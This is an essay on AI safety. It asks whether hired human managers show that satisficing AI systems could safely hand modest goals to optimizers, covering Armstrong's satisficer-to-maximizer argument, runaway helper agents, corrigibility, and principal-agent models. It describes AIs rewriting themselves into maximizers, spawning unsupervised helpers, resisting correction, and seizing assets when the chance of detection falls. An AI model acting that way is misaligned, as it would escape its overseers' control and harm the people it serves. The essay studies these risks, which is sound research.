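# What hired human managers can and cannot show about delegating modest goals to AI optimizers

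## What do people infer from hired managers, and what would make the inference strong?

A satisficer is a decision-maker that seeks an outcome that meets a set level and does not seek more, while a maximizer picks the option it expects to yield the most of what it is after. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing to describe how people in firms and public offices actually choose. AI safety researchers later adopted it because a machine with a modest goal looks less dangerous than one that pursues its goal as far as it can.

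A satisficer, which has a modest goal, can delegate its task to a maximizer. People often do this. For example, a family that wants a steady income from its business hires a manager whose pay rises with every dollar of profit, and the family usually does fine or loses an amount it can survive. Some people find that record reassuring about giving modest goals to an AI optimizer, an AI system that searches hard for ways to raise a given objective. Whether the record justifies their confidence depends on why the losses under human managers stayed small.

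### Simon's "good enough"

In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a 1934–5 field study of Milwaukee's recreation program, which two agencies ran together. The agencies' heads agreed on the program's aims but still quarreled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve on each side, but nobody had any way to measure that. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play with adult guidance, and each judged the budget accordingly.

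That episode supplied the theme of Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). By Simon's own later account, the book described "bounded rationality" mainly by what people lack: they don't know all their alternatives, they are unsure about outside events, and they can't calculate the consequences of what they do. A positive account came in 1955, when Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replaced the usual scale of better and worse outcomes with a function that takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. (The word "satisfice" followed a year later.)

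Simon's example is a house sale. The seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price, which psychologists would call the aspiration level, and takes the first offer that clears it. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. Simon expected readers to object that any rational seller would rather have $25,000, and he gave two answers. The seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, or extra money may matter so little beyond a certain point that a two-valued function is close enough to the seller's real preferences. Settling for an acceptable option can also greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon tried the method on two chess positions, where sixteen moves allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and found that looking for a good move rather than the best one left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

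Aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so an owner who easily gets 5% may come to see 7% as the least worth accepting. Simon also distinguished everything an organism could do from the smaller set of options it considers, and expected it to search more widely when the smaller set held nothing good enough. The larger set is the action set, which is everything an agent can do, including things the person delegating to it hasn't thought of. Among other things, hiring someone cleverer lets the owner reach more of the action set.

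Satisficing can still be sensible. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that whether satisficing or optimizing works better depends on the situation. Optimizing usually does better when people know every option, every outcome and the probabilities. When they can't list the possible outcomes in advance, or can't compute the best choice, satisficing can beat more elaborate methods. Choosing someone to run a business for the next ten years is clearly a decision of the second kind.

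### An owner, a manager and 5%

Suppose an owner has $2 million invested in a hotel and is content with a 5% return. The owner hires a manager for a salary plus 10% of the profit. Economists call the owner, who delegates the task, the principal, and the manager, who carries it out, the agent. This manager is also a hired maximizer, meaning someone hired and rewarded to get as much of something as possible.

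The 5% is no longer part of the arrangement. The manager gets ten cents of each additional dollar of profit, however much the hotel has already made, and the pay scheme doesn't specify the point at which the owner would have been happy to stop.

Owners accept this because most of what they want is hard to measure, so they use profit, which is easy to measure, as a proxy. The Milwaukee administrators had done something similar with their budgets, and Simon listed replacing broad goals with observable subgoals among the standard ways to make an unmanageable decision manageable. The proxy causes trouble when higher profit doesn't serve the owner's purpose. For example, a manager can raise this year's profit by putting off repairs, and the owner may not find out until something breaks.

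The manager also keeps an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the least it would accept because the principal cannot see or control everything it does. Suppose this manager would have taken the job for $90,000 all told, but ends up with pay, perks and quiet afternoons worth $105,000. The rent is the extra $15,000. An owner who could watch every hour of work would dock pay for the quiet afternoons. Having many equally good applicants would also push the rent down.

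Many agents are not maximizers. Simon used the example of a secretary to explain why employment exists. The employer doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much mind which ones they are, so both benefit from a contract that leaves the choice for later. The hotel owner leaves at least as much undecided, but leaves it to someone with a strong financial interest in the decision.

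Four constraints limit the damage that interest can do. The manager has limited ability, since one person can think up only so many schemes and has limited time to carry them out. The owner can dismiss the manager, who then loses the income and probably some reputation. Courts can impose legal penalties for fraud, theft and unsafe buildings. Social norms rule out much that no contract mentions, because the manager grew up among people who would be appalled by it.

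### Who is delegating, and what people conclude

The principal in that story is a person with modest aims, but it could equally be an organization. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, Simon doubted that firms maximize profits and thought their decisions were satisfactory rather than optimal. In his Nobel lecture, a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits. AI safety researchers worry about a different kind of principal, an AI satisficer that builds or appoints an AI optimizer as its successor. The optimizer takes over the task and may continue without the satisficer.

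These principals differ in important ways. For the hotel owner, "5%" is shorthand. The owner also wants to keep the hotel, stay out of court and stay on good terms with the neighbors, and would say so if asked. Simon saw something similar when he informally tried a decision problem on students and friends. One option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. People disliked it and tried to invent safer options instead of choosing from the list. Simon gave no figures, but the result fits the ordinary picture of an owner who wants "enough" and doesn't want to gamble the business on it.

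An AI satisficer's goal may be nothing more than the target level someone wrote down. In its strict form, Simon's 1955 rule selects an act only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory. That rules out a successor that might miss the target, but allows one that always meets the target and does great damage along the way, because each outcome is scored 1 or 0 on the target alone.

Another mismatch is that people in Simon's account stop searching because they lack the information and computing power to go on sensibly, whereas a machine might have plenty of both and stop only because its designers set a threshold. Human satisficers may therefore behave as they do more because of the shortage than because of the threshold.

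People draw two different conclusions from hired managers. The safety inference is that delegating modest goals to AI optimizers is safe because owners delegate to hired managers and survive. The hand-over inference is that satisficers will hand over to maximizers, because owners already delegate in this way. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known source of an argument close to the safety inference. He holds that anyone who expects AI agents to behave radically differently from the agents economists have studied needs to give a reason. The hand-over inference is closer to a warning, and it would lend some support to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who has argued on other grounds that a satisficing AI would tend towards maximizing. Readers who accept the hand-over inference but reject the safety inference have the most reason to worry.

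The two inferences need separate support, because the safety inference depends on why owners' losses stayed bounded and the hand-over inference depends on why owners hire maximizers. If owners hire them because they lack time and skill, an AI satisficer that has both may not do the same. If they hire them because courts and the power to dismiss make the risk reasonable, a satisficer without those protections has less reason to copy them. If they hire them because "more profit" is the easiest instruction to write and check, that reason applies fairly well to machines too. Human owners probably have all three reasons, so their habit is weak evidence about any one of them.

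### When one case is evidence about another

Both conclusions are arguments by analogy. In the general form described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source case resembles a target case in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. John Maynard Keynes supplied the vocabulary for such arguments in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on it in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Hesse laid the two cases side by side, a method that works well for delegation.

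| Feature | Hired manager | AI optimizer | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal would be content with a set level | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| The agent pursues a proxy with no stopping point | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| The principal cannot see everything the agent does | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| The agent is one person with one working life | Yes | No | Negative |
| The four constraints hold the agent back | Yes, to some degree | Open | Neutral |
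| Losses stay bounded | Usually | To be inferred | The feature in question |

Counting similarities is a bad way to judge whether an analogy supports a conclusion, though John Stuart Mill held roughly this view and textbooks still advise that more similarities make an analogy stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has exactly the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one color gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do. Counting also invites bias, because people will think of similarities or differences depending on whether they favor the analogy, and there is no agreed list to check them against.

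The relevance of the similarities between two cases matters more than their number. For Hesse, a similarity is relevant if it is causally linked, in the source case, to the feature being inferred. The analogy fails if the target lacks something essential to that causal link. For example, physicists once reasoned fruitfully about heat by treating it like a flowing fluid, but then they discovered that heat is not conserved. Because conservation is central to how fluids flow, Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable after that discovery.

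Hesse's causal requirement is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as well. The guess was a good one, though he had no causal account linking those twelve properties to attraction by points. But his next words were "Let the experiment be made." A loose analogy is a respectable reason to run a test, but it is worth much less when the test itself is what we fear.

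The philosopher Paul Bartha keeps the core of Hesse's idea in a more flexible form. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further one, which may be a cause, a strong correlation, a mathematical proof, or whatever else suits the subject. He also requires that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference in a feature on which that connection depends. He tests an analogy by examining what the connection relies on, not how alike the two cases look. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the guess, we list what the proof about squares relies on and check whether any of it is known to fail in three dimensions.

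To judge whether the safety inference carries over from hired managers to AI, we can list what limited owners' losses under managers and check which of those causes would be missing with an AI. A difference between managers and AIs weakens the inference when it involves one of those causes. For example, an AI optimizer's lack of a pension matters only if fear of losing one kept managers honest, and its lack of a childhood matters only if managers' scruples came from their childhoods.

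Differences between two cases can also strengthen an inference from one to the other. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used this to argue that Mars might have supported simple life. The argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, because ancient Mars was warmer and cold is bad for life. Similarly, if some human trait, such as a wish to get rich at the owner's expense, made managers more dangerous to owners, delegating to an AI without that trait would be more likely to go well than the human record alone suggests.

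### How far should the record move a belief?

Probabilities make the stakes of all this visible. The numbers that follow are an illustration, chosen to show how the reasoning works, and nobody should read them as estimates. Let D stand for "delegation to an AI optimizer ends in disaster" and R for "the human record of delegation is benign." Bayes' theorem gives the belief in D that someone should hold after taking R into account:

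P(D | R) = P(D) × P(R | D) ÷ [P(D) × P(R | D) + P(not D) × P(R | not D)]

Someone might start with a 30% belief that delegating to AI will be disastrous, and think the human record had a 95% chance of looking benign if so and a 98% chance if not. After seeing hotel managers behave well, their belief should be (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.285 / 0.971, or about 29%, which is a drop of less than one percentage point.

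Now suppose a benign human record has only a 20% chance of occurring if AI delegation is disastrous, and the same 98% chance as before if it is safe. The belief that AI delegation is disastrous then falls to about 8% (0.06 divided by 0.746). If the 20% were 50% instead, the belief would be about 18%.

Every version uses the same record and varies only the probability that delegating to human managers would have gone well even if delegating to an AI optimizer were disastrous. The low figure of 20% suits somebody who thinks the danger lies in the bare arrangement, an agent pushing a proxy with no stopping point. Owners have set up that arrangement countless times, so if it were ruinous in itself, there should be many known cases of ruin. The high figure of 95% suits somebody who thinks human delegation went well because of the four constraints. On that view, it would have gone well regardless,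 so its success is almost no evidence about agents that the constraints don't reach. Adding more managers to the record hardly helps, since the same constraints held all of them.

Using Bayes' theorem this way raises a technical difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people usually already know the facts behind an analogy, and conditioning on something already known doesn't change a probability. The 30% therefore has to be the belief of someone who has temporarily set aside the human record. Some philosophers would use analogy only to show that a hypothesis deserves serious consideration. The record of hired managers clearly shows this for the hypothesis that delegating to an AI could be safe, but calling delegation safe requires a fairly high probability that it is.

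For each of the four constraints, we therefore need to know whether it produced the bounded losses and whether it would bind an AI. If a constraint did little to protect human owners, its absence from the AI case barely weakens the inference to safety. If it did a lot and would also bind an AI, it moves from the neutral analogy to the positive analogy. If it did a lot but would not bind an AI, the inference is much weaker, because the 20% in the example rises towards 95% unless something else can do the same job. It is hard to tell how much each constraint did because the constraints overlap. An owner who has never threatened to fire anyone may still have been protected by the power to do so, or may have been safe without it because the courts would have sufficed, and the accounts would show no trouble in either case.

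## Why would a satisficer hand its goal to a maximizer?

The four constraints apply only once a satisficer delegates. Hotel owners plainly delegate. The best-known argument that a satisficing AI would also do so does not involve human owners. It comes from a short forum post by Stuart Armstrong and rests on one inequality.

### Armstrong's inequality

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an imaginary machine that assigns each paperclip one unit of utility, the score an agent gives to an outcome. Its target is an expected utility of 9, where expected utility is the average score weighted by probability. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips (0.9 × 10 = 9), so it has no need to turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

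Now compare two agents that differ only in how they choose. A U-maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U. A U-satisficer sometimes takes an option with a lower one. Therefore:

E(U | a U-maximizer is present) ≥ E(U | a U-satisficer is present)

Suppose the satisficer has found a strategy that reaches its target. It can carry out the strategy itself, or it can turn itself into a maximizer that does the job. By the inequality, becoming a maximizer works at least as well. It is also easier if the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, as it would be for a machine that already edits its own code. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers program very good rules against becoming one.

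He allowed one exception, for cases where other agents might punish an agent for being a maximizer. A commenter made the related point that an attempt to take over the world provokes opposition, so a satisficer might do better with modest demands that people are likely to grant.

The inequality holds, but it shows only that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable option, which is less than Armstrong's title suggests. A satisficer is indifferent between acceptable options, so something else has to break the tie. Armstrong's tie-breaker is ease, but a designer could choose a different one. Exact ties are rare for maximizers but routine for satisficers, so a satisficer's behavior depends heavily on a tie-breaking rule that its definition leaves out.

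The inequality also depends on the new agent maximizing exactly U. A hotel manager maximizes profit, which is only a proxy for what the owner wants, so the owner can't rely on the inequality when hiring a manager.

### Sally and the game show

A commenter called BruceyB came up with a case where the satisficer needs to change, and Armstrong added a mention of it to his post. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

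Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. So before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

Sally's problem is that she makes each decision separately. If she could choose a whole plan before the toss and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need the rewrite. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans ahead would often behave like a maximizer anyway. But another commenter pointed out that, unlike a maximizer, such a planner can still use its original tie-breaking rule whenever several plans meet the target.

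The example also works only for targets above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a lower target, Sally has no need to change. With a higher one, she would refuse the 9 anyway and still fall short on average. Even with a target of exactly 9, she needs only a binding promise to refuse the first prize. Simon's house seller, who takes the first acceptable offer, could fix the same problem by telling a broker to turn down the first bid.

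### The helper that keeps going

Another comment in the same thread describes a case much closer to hiring a manager. The commenter thought the real problem was that building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to satisfice. The helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has what it wanted.

The paperclip machine, whose goal is to have at least nine paperclips, might build a helper and instruct it to make paperclips. The ninth paperclip meets the machine's goal, but the helper has no limit, so it keeps making more. The machine has no reason to switch it off, since extra paperclips don't take the total below nine. A hotel owner, by contrast, would notice if the manager began buying up the town, and would probably object.

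A ban on self-modification doesn't prevent this, because a satisficer may still be able to write another agent's code. The designers would need each agent to pass the modest goal to the agents it creates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the same problem for corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. A corrigible agent is of little use if it replaces itself with a more capable one that resists correction. The paper proposes giving an agent the ability to reject updates to itself and to every agent descended from it, which removes its incentive to build descendants that can't be updated. Nobody has shown that a similar method would make an agent pass a target of 9 to its descendants.

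AI agents already delegate to other AI agents, and the usual arrangement is very different from the runaway helper. In the research system *SearchSwarm* (2026), a main agent sends a written brief to a sub-agent, which works separately and returns a report. Sub-agents cannot create further sub-agents, and only the main agent decides when to end the investigation. The main agent's two core actions in *AOrchestra* (2026) are to delegate a well-scoped subtask and to submit the final answer and stop. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage such teams, gives credit for tasks that are "concrete, bounded, and actionable" and counts a vague role such as "help me think" as a failure.

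So bounded delegation between machines is practical, and it seems to produce better work. Sub-agents in *SearchSwarm* tended to search aimlessly when their brief held only a simple instruction. But human designers chose the limits, so these systems are weak evidence about what a satisficer would choose for itself. The main agent, like a hotel owner, also cannot see what its sub-agents do along the way.

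### A satisficer that already has enough

Armstrong's argument is weakest when the satisficer is already on course to meet its target. A satisficer that expects 9.5 if it stays as it is has no obvious reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not. He said that if staying put were always enough, the agent would never get anything done.

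This reply works for an agent that has yet to do anything, but not for one with an adequate plan under way, such as an owner whose hotel already earns 6%. The incentive to change therefore depends on how often targets are out of reach, and designers have some control over that. But Armstrong expected that if they simply added a rule that expected utility must never fall below the target in future, the machine would blind itself or turn itself off on reaching the target, because then it could receive no bad news.

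A learning rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing shows how an excessive target can keep an agent searching. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It values each option by multiplying the option's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against the target. When an option beats the target, frequent past trials raise its value, so the agent settles on it. When the target is so high that every option falls short, frequent trials lower an option's value, so the agent keeps switching. The people Simon described would lower their aspirations at that point, but a machine with a fixed target might look for a stronger optimizer.

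### Where to put the cap

When outcomes are uncertain, "enough" can mean two different things. Armstrong's satisficer takes the average number of paperclips an option would produce and caps it at 9, so the option's score is min(E[U], 9). A commenter suggested capping each outcome at 9 before taking the average, which gives E[min(U, 9)], and this score can be very different from the first.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Capped expectation | Capped outcome |
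|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of a vast number, otherwise none | Vast | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10<sup>-100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup>, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10<sup>-100</sup> |

The last row is a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that caps the expectation is happy with it, but one that caps the outcome would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. A plain maximizer would take the gamble because its expected value is 10 paperclips rather than 9, so it would be a bad successor for the agent that caps outcomes. Capping outcomes also removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself, because if 10 paperclips count as 9, she expects 8.5 whether she does or not.

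Human owners are closer to the second kind, like those of Simon's students and friends who disliked a gamble that risked ruin. Such owners hire managers for reasons that Armstrong's inequality doesn't capture, so they are a poor model of the satisficer Armstrong had in mind.

An agent that caps the outcome is still a maximizer, as Armstrong pointed out, but of a capped quantity. It no longer has a reason to pursue long shots, but it still benefits from being more certain that nine paperclips exist. Because it can never be completely sure, it may count them obsessively, or build a powerful helper to guard and recount them.

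### Putting a ceiling on the target

An upper limit gives a satisficer a direct reason not to build a maximizer. One commenter proposed an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot 11, so this agent would strictly prefer to stay as it is.

Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, describes a "doubly bounded satisficer" that tries to keep the expected value of its utility U between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. In general it won't turn itself into a U-maximizer, which might exceed r, or a U-minimizer, which might fall below q. If nothing is uncertain, however, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a new quantity that equals 1 when U lies in the band and 0 when it doesn't, and this maximizer again has a reason to pursue certainty.

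Under uncertainty, the agent has stranger options. Suppose it will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and must pick one as its utility. Picking blindly gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the higher gives 2/3. If its target is in between, the agent can take the higher number when both exceed 1/2 and pick blindly otherwise. Armstrong gave this policy's average as 19/48, but taking the higher number some of the time can't bring the average below 1/2. The correct figure is 25/48. The correction doesn't affect his point that the policy hits a narrow band around its average and doesn't correspond to maximizing any natural quantity.

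Requiring the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11 still permits wild behavior. For example, a 1% chance of a thousand paperclips has an expected value of 10. The requirement also covers only paperclips, so the agent could build a helper that makes ten of them and maximizes something else.

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several colleagues have tried to turn the idea into working algorithms. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that is given an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable totals on one or more measures. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step the algorithm works out which totals are still achievable, chooses an action, and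 revises the aspiration so that it stays feasible. If the original aspiration is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall inside the set.

Usually many policies meet such a goal, so the agent can favor cautious actions. This answers the tie-breaking problem in Armstrong's argument more directly than a ceiling does. But the guarantee covers only the chosen measures, so whether the agent avoids building a maximizer depends on those measures and on the rules for caution.

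Dima and colleagues also describe delegation in the opposite direction. A system that maximizes something overall may split a complex job into subtasks and give the lower levels bounded targets. These targets are sometimes the easiest instructions for a maximizer to pass down, as when a company sets a sales team a quota.

Learning this behavior has been harder than planning it. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), the product of a two-month internship under Heitzig, had promising results only in simple repeated-choice problems. Heitzig's more recent work uses a softer maximizer rather than a satisficer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) has the AI softly maximize people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. One parameter controls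 how strongly it favors better actions, and Heitzig and Potham keep that parameter finite to avoid over-optimization. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a version of this objective from a list of desirable properties and examines it in stylized situations, leaving empirical tests to a companion paper.

### What language models have done so far

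A model can also drift into maximizing without any argument for doing so. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could hold a quantity near a target for 100 steps despite random shocks. Both mostly succeeded with one quantity, but when they had to manage two independent quantities, both sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its additions by about five units at a time and finished 10,978 above a target of 100, even though the overshoot reduced its reward at every step.

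Armstrong's inequality can't explain this, since a model whose goal was to meet its targets would have stopped. The models are old and weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for newer ones. It does show that a model that can hold one target may not be able to hold two, and a hotel owner who asks for "5%" usually has several other targets in mind.

The forum post *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (February 2026) argued that current models are satisficers that finish a task and stop, and that the idea of them becoming maximizers to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far." One reply attributed the stopping to limited capability and predicted that a more capable model with the same values would maximize. Another expected people to simply ask AIs to take open-ended action and make things go really well. If that is right, the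 goal of maximizing may come from the human at the top, much as it does in a hotel.

### Why owners hire maximizers

Owners have at least three reasons to hire someone who will try to maximize profit, and these reasons apply to machines to different degrees.

"As much as possible" is an easy goal to state and measure. The hotel owner can write "10% of profit" in one line and check it against the accounts. A bonus for reaching 5% would be just as short, but the manager would have little reason to try harder in a good year, and the owner may not know whether 5% is ambitious. An AI satisficer whose whole goal is a written number, however, can copy that number into its helper's instructions. If its goal is vague, it has the same difficulty as the owner and may well ask for as much as possible too.

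Expertise is also scarce. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws on a result from the theory of rational deference: under standard conditions, someone willingly delegates decisions to an expert exactly when they expect the expert to be more accurate. The result assumes that the two have the same values, but the values of owners and managers don't match entirely. The paper adds that an agent with wider reach changes which decisions come up, as well as how well it makes them. An AI satisficer might not need an expert, since a machine that can design an optimizer to run a hotel might be able to run the hotel itself. But people write chess programs that easily beat them, and writing a program to search for good moves is much easier than doing the search yourself. For problems like that, building a maximizer could be easier than solving the problem directly.

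The third reason is competition. If the hotel across the road hires an aggressive manager and cuts its prices, a relaxed hotel may no longer earn 5%, and its owner has to hire someone aggressive too. This reason probably applies to AI better than the others do, because competition can also push an AI satisficer below its target, which is when it has an incentive to look for a maximizer.

These reasons make the hand-over inference plausible, and the human record shows that agents with modest aims do sometimes hire maximizers. But we can't infer from it how often an AI satisficer would. Many owners with modest aims run their businesses themselves, so a count of hired managers misses them. Others lease out their premises for a fixed rent, which gives them exactly "enough" while the tenant pursues profit for themselves. Even a complete count of owners would give a rate for people who are short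 of time, dislike ruin and can go to court. The rate for machines depends on choices their designers have yet to make, such as how high to set the target, whether to give it a ceiling and how to break ties.

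## Does the economics of agency show that smarter agents do only modest harm?

After a satisficer delegates its task to a maximizer, the satisficer's losses depend on what the maximizer does. Economists have studied the human version of this problem for about fifty years. They model what a principal and an agent each want, know and can do, then calculate the best contract the principal can offer. In most of these models, the agent keeps a modest rent and the principal still gains from delegating. Robin Hanson's argument about AI agents starts from these models.

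### Hanson's case

Hanson made the argument in a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which replied to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as company profits or a low number of complaints about crime, while people gradually lose their influence over society's direction. Some systems also come to seek influence for themselves, and an automated company may eventually disappear with the money. Hanson read this as a claim that as AIs become more capable, they will extract agency rents so large that their human principals end up far worse off than before.

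Hanson expected something much milder. If agents do twice as much for us, they will probably collect about twice the rent, and we will lose about twice as much through imperfect delegation, but we will also get about twice the value. Economists have found many things that make agency harder, including hidden information, hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, fear of risk, and agents who are hard to replace or who can easily coordinate with each other. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Most of their models assume a perfectly rational agent, who is in a sense infinitely smart, and still produce modest rents.

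Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse by picking abler ministers, or if the whole pool of candidates became abler. Hanson suspected the opposite. He concluded that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. At the time, Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", and Hanson knew of no support in that literature for an agency apocalypse.

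A lot of ordinary hiring involves an agent who is cleverer than the principal, alarming as that sounds. People choose a surgeon because the surgeon knows more than they do, and they prefer a better surgeon to a worse one.

However, all else may not be equal, because greater ability may change other items on Hanson's list. A more capable AI may be able to hide more of what it does, and copies of one system may find it easier to coordinate than rival managers do. But one copy can easily replace another, which should push rents down. So we can't tell from the list whether AI agents will be harder to manage.

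### Where a manager's rent comes from

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why economists tend to find modest rents. Suppose a hotel's season either succeeds and brings in 100, or fails and brings in nothing. If the manager coasts, the chance of success is 0.5. Effort raises it to 0.8, but the manager gives up leisure worth 6. The owner can't see the effort and can't charge the manager for a bad season, so wages can't be negative. The manager's alternative to this job is worth 0.

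The owner does best to pay only for success. With a success wage of w, the manager will make the effort if

0.8w − 6 ≥ 0.5w

This requires a wage of at least 20. The manager then expects to earn 0.8 × 20 = 16, which leaves an agency rent of 10 after subtracting the cost of effort. The owner expects to keep 0.8 × (100 − 20) = 64.

| Case | Pay | Manager's rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can see the effort | 6 for effort | 0 | 74 |
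| Effort is hidden | 20 for success | 10 | 64 |
| Effort is hidden and all stakes double | 40 for success | 20 | 128 |
| Effort is hidden, but an abler manager finds it half as costly | 10 for success | 5 | 72 |

Doubling the stakes doubles both the rent and what the owner keeps, as Hanson expected. The abler manager takes a smaller rent and leaves the owner with 72 instead of 64, so a young ruler in this model is right to want able ministers.

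The rent exists only because wages can't fall below zero. Suppose the owner could pay the manager 10 after a good season and collect 10 after a bad one. The manager would still be 20 better off after a good season than after a bad one, but would expect to earn only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which exactly covers the effort. Hidden effort alone doesn't guarantee a rent, as the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out when a review of this literature suggested that it did.

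### A manager who can seize the assets

Suppose the same manager can also abandon the job and seize assets worth 30 to the manager. If the owner catches the manager, the manager loses the assets and pays a penalty of 20.

With a 50% chance of detection, seizing is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. Honest work is worth 10, so the manager stays honest. With a 10% chance of detection, seizing is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25, and the manager seizes. The two options are equally good when the chance of detection is 40%.

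If greater ability makes a manager harder to catch, the owner's losses jump suddenly rather than growing in proportion to that ability. Nothing changes while the chance of detection falls from 50% to 41%, but once it is a little below 40%, the owner loses whatever is within the manager's reach. The size of that loss depends on what the owner entrusted to the manager, not on the rent of 10. The manager might take a cash box worth 30 to both of them, or wreck a building worth 3,000 to get copper pipe worth 30.

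An owner who knows about this option can respond by raising the success wage. If the chance of detection is 10%, a wage of 38.75 makes honest work worth 25, the same as seizing, and the owner keeps 49. The rent has risen from 10 to 25, but hiring the manager is still worthwhile. The owner could also keep the wage at 20 and threaten a penalty of 170, if someone could enforce it. But stronger penalties can also reduce auditing, as they do in the model in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where an AI weighs the gain from a persuasive wrong answer against the risk of getting caught.

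An owner who doesn't know about the option will offer a wage of 20 and lose the assets. An owner who knows about it loses only 15, keeping 49 instead of 64. In this model, Hanson's answer therefore holds when the owner knows the manager's action set, but the harm can be much larger when the owner doesn't.

### What the standard models leave out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature on agency, with help from several economists, to find out how much could be learned from it about AI risk. They agreed that rents in these models are typically modest, but found that the models usually assume away the features that worry people about AI.

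Carlier and Davidson found only two models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, despite searching extensively and asking several contract theorists. They didn't describe their search in detail, so there may be others. Still, economists have had little reason to write such models. They more often study cases in which the principal is a sophisticated firm and the agent is a worker or customer who makes mistakes.

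This weakens the point about infinitely smart agents, because the principals in the standard models are infinitely smart too. Christiano argued that a gap in intelligence should have much the same effect as a gap in information, which is a well-known source of agency costs. Hanson replied that only gaps in certain kinds of information cause agency failures, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't obviously have much more of this information.

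Another commenter raised the more basic problem that a fully rational principal can refuse to delegate, so it never expects to do worse by delegating than by keeping control. A model with such a principal therefore can't produce the outcome Hanson took Christiano to be predicting, whatever the agent is like.

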